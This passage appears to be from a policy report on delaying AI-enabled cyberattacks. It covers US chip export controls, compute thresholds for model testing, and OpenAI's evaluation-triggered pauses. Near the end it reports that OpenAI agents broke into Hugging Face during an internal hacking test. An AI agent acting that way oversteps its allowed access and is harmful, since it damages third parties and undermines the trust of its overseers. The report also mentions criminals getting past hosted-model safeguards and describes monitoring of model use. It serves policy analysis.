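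"The Last Ones" can be used to test whether the lag for long network attacks is growing. By July 2026, the best publicly released closed models could complete it in six or seven attempts out of ten, and K3 had completed it in one. If no open model matches the closed models' July success rate by late February 2027, the lag will have grown to more than seven months.

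## How much delay chip export controls add

The open-weight models that have come closest to the leaders in hacking tests are all Chinese, and the United States has tried since 2022 to keep Chinese companies short of advanced chips. Its export controls are the largest real trial of restricting compute to delay a capability, although officials designed them for another purpose. The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, gives their aim in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as limiting China's ability to modernise its military.

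A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 may set back Chinese computing power by about six months. It would probably delay the capabilities of Chinese models by less than that, and there is little evidence that it would delay criminals.

### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The US export controls of October 2022 made it hard for Chinese companies to buy advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls a year later, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further by dividing the world into three groups. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. Close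 allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy nothing, and dozens of countries in between had national limits. Shortly before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

Since 2023 the rules had barred suppliers from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but they left a large gap by not saying whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and rented out their use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and that companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment (May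 2026) said these customers were reserving capacity for five to seven years at a time, and called the arrangements perfectly legal. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement that Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

### The remote-access rule

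Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of a chip's speed. It multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

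TPP of one H100 = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

and the limit is 12,000,000 / 15,832, or about 758 H100s. That is small beside a frontier cluster but not trivial. If 758 H100s ran at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months.

Suppliers must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by splitting its work among linked sites, or by having a foreign firm train a model on its behalf. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, so a data centre needs permission if it later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, according to National Law Review. Operators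 already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks these countries carry a high risk of diversion. Shipments to customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them every month.

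Another exemption covers chips used only for recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that an app shows each user. Systems that can generate new content don't qualify, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The repeal makes little difference to misuse because the control had never been in force in practice. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also applied the control only to closed models, so it would not have stopped anyone from publishing weights.

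### ChinaTalk's estimate of six months

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, modelled the rule's effect and estimates that the computing power available to Chinese companies reaches a given level about six months later than it would have without the rule. The estimate includes chips in China and rented chips abroad, but only in clusters of more than 2,000.

In ChinaTalk's model, rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese AI compute and about a third of the compute in clusters that could train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. These figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk calls them illustrative, and in April it put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that the share could reach about a third by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet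 Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

ChinaTalk expects slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, so a six-month delay requires stopping a little over half. How much the rule stops depends on how much rented compute it legally covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much leaks through anyway. For example, if the rule covers 95%, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and 30% of the remainder leaks, the rule would stop 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 53%. ChinaTalk attributes about half of the spread in its results to uncertainty about how much rented compute the rule would stop.

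ChinaTalk warns that it has modelled compute and not capability, and expects the gap in capability to be narrower because followers can copy, distil or steal. Algorithms also keep improving during the delay, which shortens it further. If a country's compute grows by a factor *c* each year and better algorithms cut the compute a capability needs by a factor *g*, then a delay of *D* months in compute delays the capability by

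*D* × ln(*c*) / (ln(*c*) + ln(*g*)).

The table assumes that Chinese compute doubles every year and that each ten points stopped adds one month of delay. It uses two of the earlier estimates of *g*.

| Rented compute stopped | Delay in compute | Delay in capability if *g* = 3 | Delay in capability if *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 1.9 months | 1.0 month |
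| 80% | 8 months | 3.1 months | 1.6 months |

ChinaTalk's six-month figure converts to a little over two months of capability at the slower rate of algorithmic progress, and just over one month at the faster rate. The calculation could understate the delay, since a shortage of chips may also slow research on algorithms. It also treats China as a single developer, although some companies depend on rented chips far more than others.

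### Smuggling and enforcement

About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia. This concentration makes export controls easier to enforce. Officials know where the buildings are, and the owners need a steady supply of American chips.

The recommender exemption could undo much of this advantage. DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites and gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ByteDance has an obvious use for recommender systems, and BIS will have to decide whether the chips are used for anything else. Chris McGuire, a China analyst, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

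Smugglers had found ways around the earlier controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, is under criminal investigation over whether it helped to supply China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November, it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its blacklist, the Entity List.

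Chinese companies have also built several large clusters with smuggled chips, some using Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. But industry insiders told the newspaper that these clusters fall far short of what training requires, which is why the companies rented so much computing power abroad. Smuggling can therefore weaken the rule without making it useless. The insiders also said that Chinese companies were exploring data centres in Europe and the United States, through local firms with no visible link to China. According to ChinaTalk, the current rule does not cover data centres in the United States.

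More fundamentally, the US government may not want to enforce its own controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip with about the same TPP as the H100, to approved Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China. If all the chips had arrived, and each was about as fast as an H100, they would have equalled nearly three quarters of the rented compute that the new rule targets. This administration or a future one could cancel most of the rule's effect by approving direct sales.

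BIS will review licence applications case by case and has published no criteria for deciding them. Its authority to regulate remote access is also in doubt. In a 2009 opinion it advised that remote access to computers was not an export, and Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argues that the law lets it regulate only goods, software and technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. A data-centre owner with a cancelled contract would have good reason to challenge that authority in court.

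Even so, companies began to comply before BIS enforced anything. Oracle had cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials expressed concern. After the rule came out, Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

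### Chinese chips

If Huawei and other Chinese companies can make enough good chips, American export controls will matter less each year. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He blames the controls for giving Huawei this opening, and compares them with a law he voted for in 1998 that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded to that law by designing satellites without American parts.

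The comparison with satellites partly holds, because the controls leave Chinese chip makers with almost no competition from Nvidia at home. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), an economist at Hong Kong University calls this great news for them. But the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry anyway, and its current five-year plan emphasises home-grown technology, so some of Huawei's growth would probably have happened without the controls. China is also at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to the Hindustan Times article, so Chinese customers can't simply switch suppliers as satellite buyers did.

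DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to people familiar with the work. If it succeeds using mainly those chips, it will show that Chinese hardware can support a large training run. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can run reliably for long enough. He also said that Chinese chip makers still can't supply enough capacity for training. The remote-access rule may therefore have the most effect in the next year or two and less after that.

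### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may turn parts of these controls into law. The Senate attached three measures to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include the measures in the final text. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

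The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Blackwell to China and restrict remote access to them. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described the version that lawmakers circulated in November as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, targeting the country's domestic chip supply, which the remote-access rule does not cover. Lawmakers have softened the Match Act so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

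Legislation would answer some of the doubts about BIS's authority, and an administration could not drop a statutory ban as easily as it dropped the Diffusion Rule. But the sponsors failed in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got an earlier chip measure removed from the same annual bill.

### From less compute to later misuse

The controls delay misuse only if a shortage of compute delays Chinese models, that delay carries over to the models whose weights anyone can download, and criminals are waiting for those models. The evidence for each of these conditions is weaker than for the one before it.

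Fair evidence suggests that the shortage will delay some models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites people who know the companies' plans. Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad and has released a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses that access completely, which would move Kimi K4 from about January 2027 to mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release and may slip into 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and Reuters published them when the rule was only a week old.

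Export controls also explain only part of the delay. One of the sources said that GLM-5.5 was late partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects those blocks to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented chips to slow the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. If Z.ai and Moonshot both release models late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from limited access to chips.

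Scarcity also pushes developers to use computing power more efficiently. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times as large. An attacker would benefit from such a gain immediately. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes China's adaptations to the controls as increasingly durable, so the adaptations may outlast the shortage that prompted them.

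The effect on open-weight releases is less certain. Moonshot published K3's weights within weeks of launching the model, so a delay to K4 could also delay the release of its weights. But the public needs only one capable developer to publish its weights, and Chinese companies differ in how much they depend on rented chips. Triolo puts Moonshot and Alibaba among the more dependent, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If DeepSeek finishes V5 on time and publishes it, Moonshot's six-month delay will do little to keep the capability from criminals. American companies also publish weights, as Reflection did with Beam, and the export rules don't restrict their supply of chips.

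The compute shortage may even encourage China to release models openly. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that the Chinese government supports open weights partly to make up for its lack of compute. They also think it is moving towards keeping the most sensitive models inside China. Doing so could delay criminals elsewhere by much more than a few months, but the decision would depend as much on Beijing's view of its own security as on American rules.

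The last step, from a later download to a later attack, rests more on reasoning than on observation. A delay withholds only new abilities, because criminals keep GLM-5.3, K3 and every other model already published, and can run them on far fewer chips than the rule covers. They can also try to get past the safeguards of a hosted American model. The delay matters most for abilities that no open model yet has, such as reliably completing a long attack on a company network. For those, the rule plausibly adds a month or two if BIS enforces it reasonably well, and possibly six months if every leading open developer is as exposed as Moonshot.

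Theft of American models could remove whatever delay export controls add. ChinaTalk discusses whether Chinese developers will try harder to steal these models now that they have fewer chips to train their own, and concludes that American companies need better security.

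## Using training compute to decide which models are tested

Export controls use computing power to influence who can train a leading model. Some governments also use compute thresholds to decide which models to examine more closely. In the European Union, developers must test models above the threshold for serious risks, and officials can have a model withdrawn from the market. No US federal statute yet requires anyone to test a model before release, although three bills would introduce outside checks and let the government block a dangerous model.

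### From a number to a test

Thorough testing takes experts weeks and usually needs the developer's help, so regulators have to choose which models to test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that developers should notify the regulator when a training run exceeds a compute threshold. The developer or an outside tester would then evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs.

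Compute suits the first step because developers can estimate it from their plans before training begins, when there is no model to test. The calculation is also simple. An Nvidia A100, an older chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, so 10^25 FLOP would take 5,300 of them about ten weeks at full speed. A cloud company that knows how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can roughly check the customer's figure without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who trains with less compute will generally get a weaker model. Small companies mostly avoid the burden because they can't afford such large runs.

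In the same paper, Heim and Koessler warn against letting training compute alone determine a model's safeguards. Compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities and an even rougher guide to its danger, because only some of the new abilities that tend to come with more compute help people do harm. They would still allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if tests show they are unnecessary.

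*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which stronger safeguards must apply. A risk threshold is a direct limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might bar a company from releasing a system that adds more than a few percentage points to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

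Other industries use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as well, and a company that had to stay below a limit would be tempted to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those thresholds.

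Suppose a government decided that a new model must not raise the yearly chance of a major attack on a city's hospitals by more than one percentage point. Analysts would identify the steps of such an attack that criminals can't manage today. The capability threshold might then be a certain success rate at those steps on a simulated hospital network. A compute threshold would only ensure that someone tests the models most likely to reach that rate.

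### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

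The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can call on the developer to reduce that risk. It can also call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A test result can therefore lead to a model's removal from the European market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so it might not act until people are already using the model. By then a recall would do little about an open-weight model.

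California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for testing and managing catastrophic risks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, for example by releasing a model that the plan says it should hold back, but the act doesn't give the state power to stop the release.

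New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition.

Illinois has since adopted a frontier safety law too. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws that put obligations on developers. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have replaced all three with federal rules.

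The federal government had a compute threshold of its own from October 2023 to January 2025. President Biden's executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models, including how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The order let officials see test results but did not let them block a release because of those results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

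### The White House's present practice

The Trump administration's official policy is to test models by agreement with their developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a framework in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

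In practice, the process has been less voluntary. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of both parties asked what legal authority the department relied on and requested its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access. In August, senators asked in the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) which public process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict.

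An administration that can act without a new law can respond quickly to an alarming test result. But unless it publishes its criteria, developers can't tell which results will lead to restrictions, and outsiders can't tell whether a restriction was really based on a test result.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer. The leading companies had endorsed outside auditors in an accord they signed with Trump in September. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes the accord as voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline may embarrass itself without breaking any law.

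### The three federal bills

As of early December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Republican Jay Obernolte. He has not formally backed the new version. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues' comparison, and its compute figure and emergency power for FRONTIER come from the July version.

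| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above 10^26 FLOP, with outside assessment of the largest developers | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally | Advanced models, before release |
| Who tests or checks | Independent organisations licensed by the government | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
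| Who can block | Commerce Secretary, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The new regulator, by refusing approval |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. MONITOR bars a developer from releasing a model until the regulator approves it, while FRONTIER lets the developer go ahead unless the government finds a reason to intervene.

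FRONTIER sets a high bar for intervention. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk to suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release, though a provisional order could come sooner. The July text in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might well qualify, but one that made it easier to steal from small businesses probably would not, even if the total damage were large.

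The July text also defines an assessment as a review of the developer's safety plan, governance, monitoring and response to risks. This is closer to an audit of the company than to a capability evaluation, and a company can have excellent procedures and still build a model that is very good at hacking. The revised bill may add audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

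SAFE AI would link testing to release most directly. Government evaluators would test each model before the company used it internally or released it, and the model would have to meet government standards. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's testing body, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or limit the "inputs" to their development. Compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could in effect cap an individual company's training compute.

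Supporters of government testing doubt that private testers can replace official reviews. Representative Josh Gottheimer told a Washington audience in November that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do so. His bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could release the model. Private organisations could hire faster than the government, but they may depend on the companies they check. The July version of FRONTIER requires an annual report on the verifiers' independence from the AI industry.

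SAFE AI's other weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill's requirements would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall about fivefold in that time.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but WPXI reports that there is no consensus on what a final bill should include, and Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry.

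### What the count misses

A model's training FLOP total depends on which stages of training are counted. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that later stages usually add about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and that developers repeat these stages too often to keep recalculating the total. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, twice California's threshold.

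Their argument about size was reasonable in 2024, but reinforcement learning has grown a great deal since. Reflection's Beam spent about 135,000 chip-days in pretraining and roughly 294,000 in reinforcement learning. Its pretraining reached only a third of the EU's threshold, but if the chips had performed as many operations a second in both stages, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. The true total is probably lower, because chips usually run slower than that in reinforcement learning. Still, whether the law presumes that a model like Beam is risky could depend on whether reinforcement learning is counted. The EU and California both count later training by the developer, which now looks like the better choice.

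Neither rule deals well with changes that other people make. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning rarely comes near that threshold, but it can matter a great deal for misuse. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model, so the two have the same pretraining compute, but GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking.

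Distillation hides compute in another way, because a distilled model benefits from another model's training, but only the compute used in its own training counts towards its total. The EU's rule includes the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, but not the far larger amount used to train the generating model, which may belong to someone else.

Training compute excludes inference, the computation used to run a model after training. In UK AISI's simulated company network, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so an attempt of that length by a model of Beam's size would use about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or around a millionth of its pretraining compute. Adding inference to the total would therefore hardly change it, even when a longer attempt let a model succeed where a shorter one failed.

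Specialised biology models are the most serious omission for misuse, because some, like AlphaFold 2, need very little compute. The 2023 order set a lower threshold intended to cover such models, but nothing equivalent has replaced it. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and California's only to models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, so a program that only designs proteins falls outside both.

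A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024), included models designed for biology, chemistry or cyber work in its definition, but only if their training had also taken more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is at least a thousand times the compute used to train AlphaFold 2.

Governments could lower the threshold for biology again, but Hooker's example of xTrimoPGLM suggests that they would then have to examine many harmless models. It may be better to select biology models for review by their purpose. A regulator could require a safety review of any model built to design viruses or toxins, whatever its compute, and leave other protein research alone.

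### How a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous hacking ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is five times California's threshold and fifty times the EU's, so both governments hear about the model. By the catch-up formula given earlier, with *g* again the yearly fall in the compute needed, a new model with this ability will fall below a threshold *T* after

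*t* = ln(5 × 10^26 / *T*) / ln(*g*) years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Below California's 10^26 FLOP after | Below the EU's 10^25 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months | 26 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months | 17 months |

After that date, a developer could train a model with the ability without reaching either government's compute threshold for notification. The thresholds would still cover models with newer abilities, which appear first in larger training runs, but would miss more and more of the models that make older abilities available to the public.

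#### Moving the threshold

To keep covering models with the same ability, regulators would have to divide the threshold by *g* every year. Even at the threefold rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^25 within two years. The July version of FRONTIER would not have allowed this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the new Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. The 2024 Senate bill would have had officials recommend changes at least every two years, which is slow if algorithms improve 16-fold a year.

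Regulators may also have good reasons to raise a threshold. Tests may show that models just above it are harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will exceed it and find the duties harder to afford. Heim and Koessler add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand them. If hospitals and software maintainers became much better at fixing flaws, a regulator could reasonably stop testing for a hacking ability that no longer worked against them. But until such defences exist, lowering the threshold usually makes more sense when the concern is misuse, even if it means examining more harmless models.

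#### Adding the size of the company

Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms paperwork. The June draft that FRONTIER developed from covered developers that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) says this would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

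But a company's revenue is a poor guide to how much its model could be misused. A company that gives its model away may earn little from it, and a start-up's open-weight model can be as useful to a criminal as a large company's. Revenue is a better basis for assigning expensive duties, such as hosting government evaluators, than for deciding whether anyone checks a model before its weights become public.

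Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, if an operator offering them to others also earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its full speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. At $1 an hour, it buys 1.4 × 10^26. As chips get cheaper, developers can use more FLOP without exceeding a dollar threshold, and better algorithms get more ability out of each FLOP. The ability of models that fall below the threshold therefore rises faster than it would under a threshold fixed in FLOP.

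The same bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on an unreleased model during an internal test.

#### Adding capability

Capability is the best of these criteria for judging misuse risk because it concerns what an attacker could do. But regulators can't use the results of a full evaluation to decide which models should have one. Heim and Koessler therefore exclude capability evaluations from the first filter, though they support combining them with compute to catch the most capable models.

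A short test could avoid much of this problem. Developers could be required to run a standard set of hacking and biology tasks on any model before publishing its weights, whatever its training compute. If the model did as well as an earlier one that had needed special safeguards, the developer would have to notify the regulator and wait for a fuller evaluation. This would catch a capable model like GLM-5.3 even if its training compute were below the threshold. The regulator would need to repeat some of the tests to discourage developers from reporting falsely low scores.

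Training compute would still be useful for the largest runs, because a regulator can use it to identify them months before there is a model to test. A short test suits smaller models better, because the important decision for them is whether to release the weights.

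## Whether evaluations can trigger controls in time

Officials can use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, but a test reduces misuse only if somebody acts on the result before attackers can use the model. In 2026, OpenAI's own tests led it to restrict a model's hacking features within four weeks of the first warning. The tests' effect on its training runs is less certain.

### What a trigger needs

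A test can reliably trigger a control only if someone decides in advance which ability calls for action, which test measures it, how far below the dangerous level to act, and what the action will be. For example, a developer might promise to withhold a model's hacking features and delay its next large training run once the model completes a simulated attack on a hospital network in one attempt out of ten. The low threshold leaves a margin in case attackers get more out of the model than the testers did. A developer that chooses its response only after seeing the result will be choosing when it has the most to lose from a delay.

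OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has most of these parts. It defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

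OpenAI first runs automated tests on every new frontier model, having set in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. A group of OpenAI staff then weighs the scores with other evidence, can ask experts for deeper tests, and advises the company's leaders, who decide. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the framework leaves open what would allow work to resume.

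### OpenAI's cyber findings in 2026

In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the framework, this classification affected the terms of release and the security around the model but did not require OpenAI to stop training. OpenAI trained its models to refuse harmful requests, screened what users asked for, and looked for abuse afterwards. It strengthened these safeguards with each later launch.

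OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring required extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

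The test result was only one reason for these pauses. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause followed that incident. The finding of 7 August clearly caused the stricter limits on work with Astra, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that finding alone would have stopped a training run.

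*Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included some of the flaws in that test. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

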